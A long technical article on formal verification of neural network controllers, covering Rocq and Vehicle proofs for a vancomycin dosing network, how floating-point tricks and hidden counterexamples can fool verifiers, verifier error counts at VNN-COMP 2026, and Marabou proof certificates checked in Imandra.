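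The exported file contains these three properties as axioms, along with six more about the parameters. For instance, it defines ka as 9/2 and then assumes as an axiom that ka is positive, which Rocq could easily prove. The export command includes the verification cache, but the file that Daggitt and colleagues print has plain axioms, with no tactic that would check the hash of the network file.

### Assumptions inside and outside the theorem

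The main theorem is about any function f from concentrations to doses, with ψ and nonNeg as premises. The axioms come in only when a developer applies it to the trained network. The other assumptions are scattered:

| Assumption | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| The starting concentration is between 0 and 30 | Premise of the theorem |
| ka, ke, Vd and the limit have the stated values | Definitions in the exported file |
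| ttd is at least the time to peak | Left to Rocq, which can prove it because the file sets ttd to 2 |
| Temperature, white cell count, age and weight are in range | Premises of the axioms, but not of the theorem |
| The body is one compartment and the patient swallows the drug | Built into the definition of the concentration |
| The network reads the exact concentration | Built into the function that lists the doses |
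| The constants are right for this patient | Outside Rocq |
| The device delivers the dose the network chose | Outside Rocq |

The theorem has a premise about the starting concentration, but the sum C_Σ counts only the doses that the device gives. The drug already in the patient's blood affects the first dose and then drops out of the model, so the theorem bounds the drug that the device adds, not the total in the patient. With ke = 3.5 and ttd = 2 this hardly matters, because less than 0.1% of the original amount remains when the second dose is due, but it would matter for a patient who eliminates the drug slowly. Adding a term c·e^(−ke·t) to the sum would make the theorem cover the total, and the same induction would work because this term only falls.

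Fixing temperature and white cell count is also a simplification, since both change during treatment. Marabou checked ψ for every combination in range, so a version of the theorem in which f changes from dose to dose should be provable too. A more serious problem is that real patients can leave the verified range. The training simulation keeps both values within set limits, but a real patient's fever can pass 40 °C, and a healthy white cell count can be below 7.5 thousand, so even a patient who recovers may leave the range. The axioms don't cover the network's doses there.

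In the training simulation, the volume Vd depends on the patient's age and weight. In ψ it is fixed at 10, because multiplying the network's output by a quantity that varies with its inputs would not be linear. Marabou's result therefore covers patients of all ages and weights, but only if their volume is 10. With a volume of 8, every concentration would be 25% higher, and a first dose of 700 would peak at about 36. Sirman and colleagues call the specification generic over patients because the user can supply new constants and run Marabou again. Since the peak falls as the volume grows, a single run with the smallest plausible volume would cover all larger ones, but it would restrict the doses for everyone.

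The model also describes a swallowed drug, but doctors normally give vancomycin for serious infections into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. An instantaneous injection would raise the concentration by D/Vd, about 2.4 times the peak in the model. Hospitals infuse the drug slowly, which gives a lower peak than an instantaneous injection would, but ψ as stated does not cover infusion. Sirman and colleagues chose the one-compartment model because it is easy to verify, and they acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin have several compartments.

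The model also leaves out sensor error, which the car model includes. If a reading is 1 too low, the network may choose a dose that takes the true concentration to 31.

### The earlier proofs with KeYmaera X and NCubeV

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) proved safety without a time limit for systems with a neural network controller, before Vehicle had a continuous example. They start from a control envelope, which describes all the actions a controller may safely take.

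*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) illustrates the method with a car at a position p > 0 that must never reach 0. The controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds. The envelope of allowed velocities contains every v with p + T·v > 0, and a proof in KeYmaera X shows that any controller that stays within it keeps p > 0 forever. ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a condition on the controller's inputs and outputs. For the network, the condition is that whenever p > 0, the output v satisfies p + T·v > 0.

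Teuber and colleagues prove on paper a general theorem stating that if a sound verifier finds no counterexample to this property, the system is safe with the network in place of the envelope.

For realistic systems the condition is often nonlinear. For example, a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore built the verifier NCubeV, which handles polynomial properties of ReLU networks. They applied it to networks with 270 ReLUs that advise pilots how to avoid colliding with an aircraft in level flight. They analysed eight previous advisories and found that the networks were safe after two and unsafe after six. In one case, a network told a climbing pilot to descend, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

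Teuber and colleagues object that Vehicle can import only linear properties, which limits its use for realistic systems. The vancomycin case is a partial answer. Its dynamics are nonlinear, but its ψ is linear because the peak is proportional to the dose. A braking car has no such property. KeYmaera X can also reason about differential equations that have no explicit solution, whereas the Rocq development starts from the explicit formula for the concentration. It is easy to check by hand that this formula solves the model's equations, but the theorem does not include that step.

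Vehicle's postulate lets Rocq check that the two halves fit together. In the vancomycin case, Marabou checked properties of a function with five inputs, split at 99% of the limit and stated with rounded exponentials, while the theorem needs a property of a function with one input and exact exponentials. A person joining the results by hand would have to confirm that the split leaves no gap, that the rounding goes in the right direction and that the tiny doses do no harm. With the axioms in the file, Rocq checks a proof of each. If Marabou had checked concentrations only up to 25, the developers could not have proved ψ up to 30.

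In the paper by Daggitt and colleagues, the verification command in the text sets ka to 3.5 and ke to 4.5, but the Rocq file in the appendix swaps these values. A first dose of 900 peaks at 29 with the command's values and at 37 with the file's, so a network that passed the check with the command's values could violate the axiom in the file. The mismatch is probably a mistake in the text, since Vehicle stores the parameters in the cache with the verdict, and an export from that cache should use the same values.

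Rocq's checks do not extend to Vehicle's compiler or to Marabou, so the vancomycin theorem depends on both, as the car theorem does.

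## Recorded wrong answers from neural network verifiers

A verifier can report a false counterexample, which the user can detect by running the network on it, or report that a property holds when some input violates it. Only the second error leads to a false postulate, and a few test runs are unlikely to reveal it.

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) write that errors can be expected even from the best verifiers, because their code may have bugs and because they use floating-point numbers for speed, which introduces rounding errors. They add that proving a whole verifier correct is usually infeasible. Two of them, Guy Katz and Haoze Wu, also develop the verifier Marabou.

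### Rounding

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found counterexamples to a complete verifier's reports that a pretrained network was robust around certain inputs. They also designed the architecture and weights of networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must allow for rounding in both the network's and the verifier's calculations.

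Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, hid a backdoor in a network. The verifier MIPVerify missed it because of rounding, although its method is exact in theory.

The car's controller can illustrate how such a network works. Single-precision numbers just above 2²⁵ (33,554,432) are 4 apart, so adding 1 to 2²⁵ gives 2²⁵ again. Suppose one part of the network computes

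d = (1 + 2²⁵) − 2²⁵.

The exact value of d is 1, but single-precision arithmetic gives 0. If the controller returns y − 2x + 2d, then r is exactly 2 for all readings, which is outside the margin of 1.25. A verifier that calculates in single precision and ignores rounding would find r = 0 and report that the property holds.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues proposed changing the weights very slightly before verifying. In this example, changing one copy of 2²⁵ by one part in a million changes d by about 34, so the verifier would find a violation. They expected other numerical attacks to remain possible.

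The pretrained network in Jia and Rinard's first experiment is more worrying than a network with a weight of 33 million, because nobody had designed it to mislead a verifier. Most engineers would notice a weight that large in a car's controller.

### The network that runs in the car

A verifier can also be right about the exact network while the car's computer gets a different output. Suppose the controller returns y − 2x + 2 − 2d. Then r is exactly 0, so the property holds by a wide margin. Software that uses single precision computes d = 0 and r = 2, and the car could leave the road.

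Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed software's output. They built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the precision of its numbers or the order in which it adds them, and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to these networks.

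The number d shows how a network can detect both the precision and the order of addition. In double precision, which has more digits, d is 1. In single precision, d is 0 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1 if it first cancels the two large numbers. A network could therefore behave well on the engineer's workstation but badly on the car's chip.

More precise verification does not solve this. A verifier that tracks ranges in single precision and rounds the ends outwards would compute a range of 0 to 4 for d, which includes both possible values. The same method in double precision gives exactly 1, which is correct but excludes the value that the car computes. Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants, the methods used for theoretical soundness, do not give practical soundness. They also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

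### Hidden counterexamples

When a verifier reports that a hard property holds, usually nobody knows whether the report is right. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou et al., 2024) addresses this with 26 networks containing 206 planted counterexamples, so any report that a property with a planted counterexample holds is certainly wrong. Zhou and colleagues trained each network to give wrong outputs at the planted points and to behave well almost everywhere else. Many verifiers start with a quick search for counterexamples that follows the network's gradient. The planted ones are meant to escape that search, so that the verifier has to attempt a proof.

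Three ReLUs are enough to hide a counterexample in the car's controller. They can form a spike that is 0 everywhere except in a strip of x0 values 0.00002 wide, where it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. If the controller returns y − 2x plus twice the spike, it breaks the property only when the current reading lies in a band about 0.06 mm wide. The spike is flat outside the strip, so gradients there don't reveal it, and a test of 10,000 random readings would miss the band about nine times out of ten. A sound verifier would find the counterexample because it has to consider both cases of each ReLU.

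Huan Zhang, one of SoundnessBench's developers, leads the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN. That team submitted a version of SoundnessBench to VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition. The 2026 version had 60 problems, some with properties that hold and some with properties that do not. α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and one wrongly. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, answered 27 correctly and eight wrongly.

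### What the 2026 competition counted

The fullest recent record of wrong answers is the report by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran 13 tools on up to 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and running out of time carried no penalty.

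The competition organisers usually do not know the right answer. When tools disagree, any tool that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample violates the property, the tools that reported "holds" lose points; otherwise, the tool that supplied it loses points.

| Tool | Correct "holds" | Correct counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
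| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

The last column's total of 1,135 includes both false "holds" verdicts and invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The bug probably explains nearly all of Agate's 955 wrong answers, since Agate received no credit for any counterexample. Three of ACT's errors were counterexamples to properties that hold.

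That leaves 177 answers that could be false "holds" verdicts. NeuralSAT gave 86 of them and nnenum gave 54, all 140 on SafeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 SafeNLP problems and found that 418 properties hold and 662 do not. NeuralSAT was right about 390 of the 418, so at least 58 of its 86 errors concern properties that do not hold. For those, it either reported "holds" or supplied a bad counterexample, but the counts combine both kinds of error.

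A change in the rules may have produced some of the bad counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, so two contradictory answers could both be correct. In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs, and a counterexample that rounding had pushed just outside the range counted as wrong. A counterexample whose output fell short of violating the property by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, but it did not count against a tool that reported "holds". If one tool found a reading at which the car's r was 1.24995, and another tool reported that the property holds, neither would lose points.

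Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark uses problems whose correct answers are known. He generated 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, and translated each into a small network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. CORA made one error and SuperSimple made 14.

### False "holds" verdicts that nobody refutes

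The competition can detect a false "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample; otherwise the wrong answer earns 10 points. In 2026, for example, ACT reported that the property holds in all 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and received full credit. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, proved 123 of them, and ACT did much worse than α,β-CROWN on most other image classifiers. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, or some of its 200 answers may be false. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

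SobolBox samples a network's inputs, improves the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports "holds" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Even so, SobolBox received credit for 204 of them and made only two errors in total, so a good competition record doesn't show that a tool proves the properties it reports as holding. NNV and n2v made no errors, but each includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a user would need to know which method produced a result before postulating it.

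Vibecheck came second with no wrong answers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Bak's group also develops nnenum, which had 58 wrong answers. For the same reasons, the result doesn't show that Vibecheck's code is sound.

These counts do not cover Marabou, which did not enter the 2026 competition, although its team contributed one of the benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does not list it among that year's entrants either. Marabou's lack of recorded errors in those years is therefore not evidence about its reliability, and neither are the errors of NeuralSAT or nnenum.

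### Which checks would catch which errors

An engineer can guard against a false verdict by running a second verifier, by verifying a stricter property than the proof needs, or by asking for a certificate. Each of these catches different errors:

| Cause of the false "holds" | Second verifier | Stricter property | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding inside the verifier | Often, if its arithmetic differs | If the error is smaller than the margin | Yes, if the checker uses exact numbers |
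| Coding fault in the search | Usually, if the code is independent | Rarely | Yes |
| Verifier misreads the network file | Often, if it has its own reader | Rarely | Only if the checker reads the file correctly itself |
| Vehicle writes the wrong query | Only if someone writes the second query separately | Rarely | No |
| The car computes something else | No | If someone bounds the difference | No |

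Certificates are the best protection against the verifier's own mistakes. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for the competition to require certificates for "holds" verdicts, as the SAT competition already does.

A second verifier is useful only if it does not share the first one's fault. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA, the library at the core of α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could affect both. NNV and n2v come from the same group and use similar methods. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck can all call the commercial optimiser Gurobi. Under version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB standard, every team wrote its own query parser, and these parsers differed in small ways. The new version 2.0 comes with ready-made parsers, which should prevent many misreadings, but an error in one of them would affect every tool that uses it.

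The car's queries also need some preparation, because many verifiers do not accept constraints that combine inputs and outputs. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak faced this problem with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They added connections that carry the inputs to the end of the network, followed by a layer that computes the quantity of interest. For the car, the extra layer would compute

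r = 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 − 4,

and the second verifier would only have to show that r stays between −1.25 and 1.25. An engineer who derives this layer by hand from the specification also gets a check on Vehicle's compiler. The new network file must contain the same weights as the original, which a short script can confirm.

ACT includes a test that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies inside the range the verifier calculated for it. For example, if the verifier calculates a range of 0 to 1 for a neuron and a sample input gives 1.3, the verifier has a fault, even if no counterexample to the property is known. Passing the test does not prove that the verifier has no faults.

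A stricter property, such as the margin of 1.24 that allows for rounding in the car, also protects against an error of up to 0.01 in the verifier's calculation. The engineer still needs to bound the rounding error in the car. In single precision, adding up n products gives an error of at most about n × 0.00000006 times the sum of their absolute values. For a neuron with 100 inputs whose products have absolute values that add up to 50, the bound is 0.0003. Errors from early layers grow or shrink as they pass through later weights, so the engineer has to carry the bound through the whole network.

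The same formula gives a possible error of about 12 for the number d, so the engineer would see that a margin of 0.01 is useless for that network. A margin without such an error bound would not help, because the controller y − 2x + 2 − 2d has an exact r of 0 and would pass at any margin.

The developer can include the rounding in the Agda theorem by treating it as another disturbance. At every step the model would take a third outside input e, between −0.01 and 0.01, and add it to the controller's output. With the stricter property, the next position is still less than 1.24 + 0.01 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 metres from the centre. The theorem then covers the floating-point controller, as long as the bound on e is right.

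### What the counts say about a small controller

Three of the 2026 benchmarks use networks with few inputs, like the car's controller. ACAS Xu has 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Cersyve checks safety conditions for control systems with two to six inputs. TLL Verify Bench has networks with two inputs and one output, like the car's, and some are very large. The three benchmarks have 230 problems in total.

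Excluding Agate, the tools gave five wrong answers on these problems. Three were false counterexamples from ACT on ACAS Xu. The other two came from nnenum, so at most two were false "holds" verdicts. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 230 problems without an error. On the networks with two inputs, five tools settled all 32 problems, finding 20 properties that hold and 12 that do not.

This suggests that false "holds" verdicts are rare on small controllers, and that a second verifier is quite likely to finish. With only two inputs, a tool can divide the square of possible readings into small pieces and bound the output on each, which is much harder for an image with thousands of inputs. Counterexamples are also easier to find with two inputs, although the spike shows that a designed network can still have one that random tests miss.

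But one of nnenum's wrong answers was about an ACAS Xu network with only 300 neurons, and at least seven other tools found a counterexample to the property. If nnenum reported "holds", a developer using it alone would have postulated a false statement. The counts are also for particular versions of the tools, with settings that their own teams chose, so they may not apply to other releases. For the car, an engineer would learn more from running a second verifier on the two queries than from any tool's competition record.

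## Marabou's proof certificates and the checker verified in Imandra

Running a second verifier on the car's queries makes a false "holds" verdict less likely. A certificate goes further because it lets a small program check Marabou's own verdict. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), and at the time knew of no other network verifier that could justify a "holds" verdict. They checked the certificates with a C++ program, which they proposed to trust. In 2025 a team including two people who co-wrote the 2026 Vehicle paper published a checker in Imandra, with a proof that it is sound.

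### A certificate for one ReLU

Suppose a network with one input x and one ReLU computes b = x, f = ReLU(b) and y = 2f, and the property is that y < 3 whenever x ≤ 1. The query to Marabou is whether any values satisfy these three equations with x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 3. None do, since y is at most 2, and Marabou has to justify that answer.

Marabou relies on Simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, which can handle everything here except the ReLU. When the ReLU gets in the way, Marabou splits the query into two cases. In the active case b is at least 0 and f equals b, so the equations are

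```
y − 2f = 0
f −  b = 0
b −  x = 0
```

Multiplying them by 1, 2 and 2 and adding the results cancels f and b and leaves y − 2x = 0. But y is at least 3 and x is at most 1, so y − 2x is at least 1, and the active case has no solution.

In the inactive case, b is at most 0 and f is 0. The equation y − 2f = 0 is enough to rule this case out, because y is at least 3 and so the left side is at least 3.

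The certificate is a tree that follows Marabou's search. Its root records the split on the ReLU, and each leaf holds the multipliers for one of the two cases. A checker has to confirm that the ReLU is in the query and that the two branches cover both of its cases, and then multiply and add at each leaf.

Suitable multipliers always exist because of Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. In the version that Isac and colleagues use, every constraint is either an equation with 0 on one side or an upper or lower bound on a variable. Either some assignment satisfies all the constraints, or some list of multipliers combines the equations into one that the bounds rule out, but not both. They choose the signs so that the combined left side is always negative. For the active case, their multipliers would be −1, −2 and −2, which give −y + 2x, which is at most −1.

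The check does not depend on how Marabou found the multipliers. Any combination of true equations is true, so wrong multipliers cannot make a solvable query look unsolvable. For instance, with multipliers 1, 1 and 1, the sum is y − f − x = 0. If the query sets no upper limit on f, the bounds allow this, and the checker rejects the certificate. Similarly, if the query required y ≥ 2, then x = 1 would be a solution and no multipliers could prove the query unsolvable. As with SMTCoq, if the checker is correct, a bug in the search can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one.

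### Where the multipliers come from

Producing the multipliers takes little extra work, since Simplex already adds multiples of equations to one another. Marabou only has to record, for each equation it derives, what multiple of each original equation was used.

Marabou also tightens the bounds on variables as it goes, and it keeps a list of multipliers for each variable's current upper bound and another for its lower bound. In the active case above, it could reason like this:

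| New bound | Equation used | Multipliers for the three original equations |
|---|---|---|
| b ≤ 1 | b − x = 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| f ≤ 1 | f − b = 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| y ≤ 2 | y − 2f = 0 | 1, 2, 2 |

The bound y ≤ 2 contradicts y ≥ 3, so its multipliers become the certificate for the leaf. Each bound's list of multipliers refers to the original equations and bounds, so Marabou can overwrite the old list whenever it finds a tighter bound. A Simplex run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each would waste memory on steps that never contribute to the contradiction.

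Some bounds do not follow from any combination of equations. For example, f is the larger of 0 and b, so if b is at most 1, f is at most 1 too. The linear constraints only require f to be at least 0 and at least b, which puts no upper limit on f. Marabou records the derivation of such a bound as a lemma. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), each lemma entry contains the bound that triggered the lemma, the multipliers that prove that bound, and the new bound. The checker accepts a lemma only if one of its fixed list of rules applies.

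With this lemma the small example needs no split, since y − 2f is at least 3 − 2 = 1 whichever case the ReLU is in. In a larger network, one lemma can let Marabou skip a whole branch of the search tree.

The tree can still be very large, because in the worst case the number of leaves doubles with every ReLU. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. There is probably no general way to avoid this. Isac and colleagues (2022) point out that a method that always gave short certificates for "holds" verdicts would settle a major open problem in complexity theory by proving that NP equals coNP.

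### The first evaluation, in 2022

Isac and colleagues (2022) tested their version of Marabou on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft-avoidance networks, with four properties for each of the 45 networks. Marabou reported that the property holds for 113 of the queries. Their certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query.

The C++ checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, across 16 of the 113 queries. Most of these 16 queries had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many. Isac and colleagues suspected that this query contained very small coefficients or some other numerical problem.

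Marabou's verdict can be right even when the checker rejects a leaf. Isac and colleagues gave each of the 77 cases to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic, and it confirmed within 20 seconds per case that none had a solution. Rounding had probably spoiled some of the multipliers. The experiment also suggests a way to repair certificates. SMT solvers are far too slow on whole networks, but by the time Marabou reaches a leaf it has fixed enough ReLUs to make the remaining problem easy, so a solver that produces proofs could supply one for the rejected leaf.

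Producing certificates made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the original search. The 5.7% figure is probably a little low, because Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, and an ordinary user would have those methods on.

### What the Imandra checker proves

The C++ checker is much simpler than Marabou, and it avoids division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. But nobody had proved it correct, and it still uses floating-point numbers. A rounding error like the one in the number d could make a sum that should be 0 come out negative, and the checker would then accept an invalid leaf.

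Desmartin, Isac and colleagues described a first version of the Imandra checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024). They had proved the mathematics at the leaves, but not that the whole program was sound. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof for the whole tree. Imandra can both run a program and prove facts about it, so the program proved sound is the one that checks the certificates. Imandra's real numbers have unlimited precision, so the checker doesn't round.

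The checker takes a query and a tree. The query consists of the equations, an upper and a lower bound for every variable, and the list of ReLUs. For each ReLU, Marabou adds a variable a for the difference f − b, which is never negative. The small example then has the equations

```
y − 2f     = 0
f −  b − a = 0
b −  x     = 0
```

A split now changes only bounds. In the active case, a becomes 0 and b is at least 0. In the inactive case, f becomes 0 and b is at most 0. The equations stay the same throughout the tree, so every list of multipliers has the same length.

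At each ReLU split, the checker confirms that the ReLU is in the query's list, computes the bounds for both branches, and continues into each. Marabou sometimes also splits on a single variable, with one branch for values up to some number k and one for values from k upwards. The checker handles these splits too.

At a leaf the checker combines the equations using Marabou's multipliers and then works out how much of each bound to add so that all the variables cancel. For the active case this gives

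(−y + 2x + 2a) + (y − 3) + 2(1 − x) + 2(0 − a) = −1.

The first bracket is a combination of the equations, so any solution would make it 0. The other brackets express the bounds y ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and a ≤ 0, so a solution would make each of them at least 0. The total would then be at least 0, but it is −1, so the active case has no solution. The soundness proof needs this direction of Farkas' lemma, which takes nearly 200 lines to prove in Imandra, including supporting lemmas. The checker does not need the other direction, which guarantees that multipliers exist, because Marabou supplies them.

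By the soundness theorem, if the checker returns true for a query and a tree, then no assignment satisfies the query's equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. The proof is by induction on the tree. The leaf case follows from the argument above. For a split, Desmartin and colleagues prove that any solution of the parent query also solves one of the two branches, so if neither branch has a solution, the parent has none.

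The theorem gives no guarantee about rejected certificates. A certificate may be rejected because the verdict is false or because the verdict is true but the multipliers are bad, as with the 77 leaves in 2022. The checker can report which part of the tree failed, so a user could pass that part to an SMT solver.

### Which queries it covers

Desmartin and colleagues present the checker for networks with ReLUs and for properties that put bounds on the outputs, but they say that the method supports any linear property. The car's queries, which combine inputs and outputs, can be put into this form with an extra variable. Suppose the controller is exactly −16·x0 + 8·x1 + 4, the formula for which r is always 0. Write k for a variable whose bounds are both 4, and s for the quantity that the low-side query limits to 2.75:

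```
y0 + 16·x0 − 8·x1 − k = 0
s − 16·x0 + 8·x1 − y0 = 0
```

Adding the equations gives s − k = 0. But s is at most 2.75 and k is 4, so s − k is at most −1.25. The certificate is a single leaf with the multipliers 1 and 1. The size of the contradiction, 1.25, equals the margin in the specification because this controller uses none of that margin. The high-side query works the same way. A trained controller would need splits or lemmas, and the contradictions would usually be smaller.

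Desmartin and colleagues say that other piecewise-linear functions, such as max-pooling (which takes the largest of several values), would be fairly easy to add. Functions such as tanh are harder because verifiers replace the curve with straight lines that enclose it, and Marabou does not generate proofs for that step.

The biggest gap is that Desmartin and colleagues have implemented the lemmas in Imandra but have not proved them sound. They regard lemmas as key to verifying larger networks. For their experiments, they turned off the ReLU-based lemmas in Marabou.

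### The cost of checking in Imandra

Desmartin and colleagues used two sets of queries. One concerns a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles on curved paths, and the other a controller for a robot. The average times per query, in seconds, were:

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's search | 5.40 | 5.62 |
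| C++ checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The Imandra checker took more than four times as long as Marabou's search, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness to exact arithmetic and to linked lists, which make proofs easier but programs slower. They expect a data structure that skips zeros to help considerably, because most entries in a neural network's equations are zero.

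These averages leave out 50 certificates larger than 5 MB, 17 from the vehicle set and 33 from the robot set. That limit is low for a big network. Each leaf needs one multiplier per equation, and this encoding has two equations per ReLU. If nearly all of the 20,000 nodes in the car's first controller were ReLUs, each leaf would have about 40,000 multipliers. Stored as eight-byte numbers, zeros included, these would take up about 320 kB, so a 5 MB file could hold only about 15 leaves. The vancomycin network, with 193 ReLUs, is much closer in size to the networks in these tests.

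### Smaller proofs

Marabou normally stores every lemma it learns during the search, and many of them turn out to be useless. Isac and colleagues (2025) remove the useless ones while the search is still running.

Whenever Marabou closes a leaf, the new method identifies the bounds used in the contradiction. The proof keeps the lemmas that supplied those bounds and every lemma they depend on. When Marabou finishes a branch, it deletes the lemmas from that branch that no contradiction has used, directly or indirectly.

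A further step uses slack to remove lemmas. In the small example, the lemma f ≤ 1 gives y − 2f ≥ 1, a stronger bound than the contradiction requires. If the query had started with the bound f ≤ 1.4, then y − 2f would still be at least 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 without the lemma, which would then be unnecessary. Isac and colleagues consider the lemmas one by one and drop those whose removal still leaves a contradiction. Their best-performing version starts with the lemmas that depend on the most others, since removing one of these may make several more unnecessary.

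The tests of the method used six sets of queries. The table gives results with the C++ checker, averaged over the queries that every version solved. Size is the total number of lists of multipliers for leaves and lemmas.

| Queries | Size before | Size after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) | Change in verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 | 8.2 | +8% |
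| Cersyve | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 | 2.8 | +20% |
| CORA | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 | 365 | +10% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 | 0.11 | +7% |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +8% |

CORA here is a set of queries about classifiers for handwritten digits, not the verifier of the same name. MaxLeaky is a new set of queries about a small wine classifier with max-pooling and ReLUs. Overall, the proofs became 37–82% smaller and took 30–88% less time to check, while the verifier usually took 7–20% longer.

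Checking can be slow even in C++, as the CORA row shows. Before minimisation, the checker took longer than Marabou's search, which averaged 1,278 seconds. The CORA networks have seven layers of 250 ReLUs each.

The new methods also save memory. On ACAS Xu, with 16 GB of memory and a five-hour limit, the old method solved 123 of the 180 queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. Removing the lemmas that no contradiction used, without the slack step, raised the total to 151, and the other 29 ran out of time. The version in the table solved 140. On the wine classifier, the new methods solved slightly fewer queries than the old one because the extra bookkeeping outweighed a fairly small saving.

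One ACAS Xu query still either failed the check or ran out of memory. Isac and colleagues compare it to the troublesome query of 2022 and suspect that the proof-producing Marabou is numerically unstable on this query.

Minimisation removes lemmas from a certificate but does not remove leaves from its proof tree. The certificates in the Imandra tests had no ReLU lemmas, so minimisation would not have made those tests faster. It will help only once the Imandra checker can accept certificates with lemmas, an extension that Isac and colleagues plan to make.

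The proofs may also speed up the verifier's search. SAT solvers owe much of their speed to clause learning, in which a solver works out why one part of the search failed and skips other parts that would fail for the same reason. Isac and colleagues suggested in both papers that the proofs could supply such reasons for neural networks, and *PICID* (2025), a paper on proof-driven clause learning, uses the same proof trees and Farkas multipliers. If a verifier needed the proofs for its search, its developers would have a reason to make it always produce them.

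### What a reader still has to trust

A certificate moves most of Marabou out of the trusted base, but the theorem in Imandra begins with the query's equations and bounds. Everything that produces those remains:

| Component | Verdict alone | With the C++ checker | With the Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's search and Simplex | Trusted | Checked | Checked |
| Rules for ReLU lemmas | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, if the certificate uses any |
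| Code and arithmetic of the checker | – | Trusted | Proved sound, with exact numbers |
| Imandra and the software that runs it | – | – | Trusted |
| Marabou's preprocessing | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Marabou's ONNX reader | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Vehicle's compiler | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Rounding on the car's computer | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |

Marabou preprocesses the query before the search, simplifying it and tightening its bounds. The 2022 version does this before it starts recording the proof, so the certificate doesn't cover this step. Suppose the query in the small example asked for y ≥ 1, which x = 0.5 satisfies, and a fault in preprocessing recorded the bound b ≤ 0.4. Both cases would then be contradictory, because y − 2b would be at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the active case and y would be 0 in the inactive case. The checker would correctly accept a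 certificate for the wrong query. A misread ONNX file would have the same effect. If preprocessing settles a query by itself, there may be no certificate, as happened with some of the queries in the Imandra tests.

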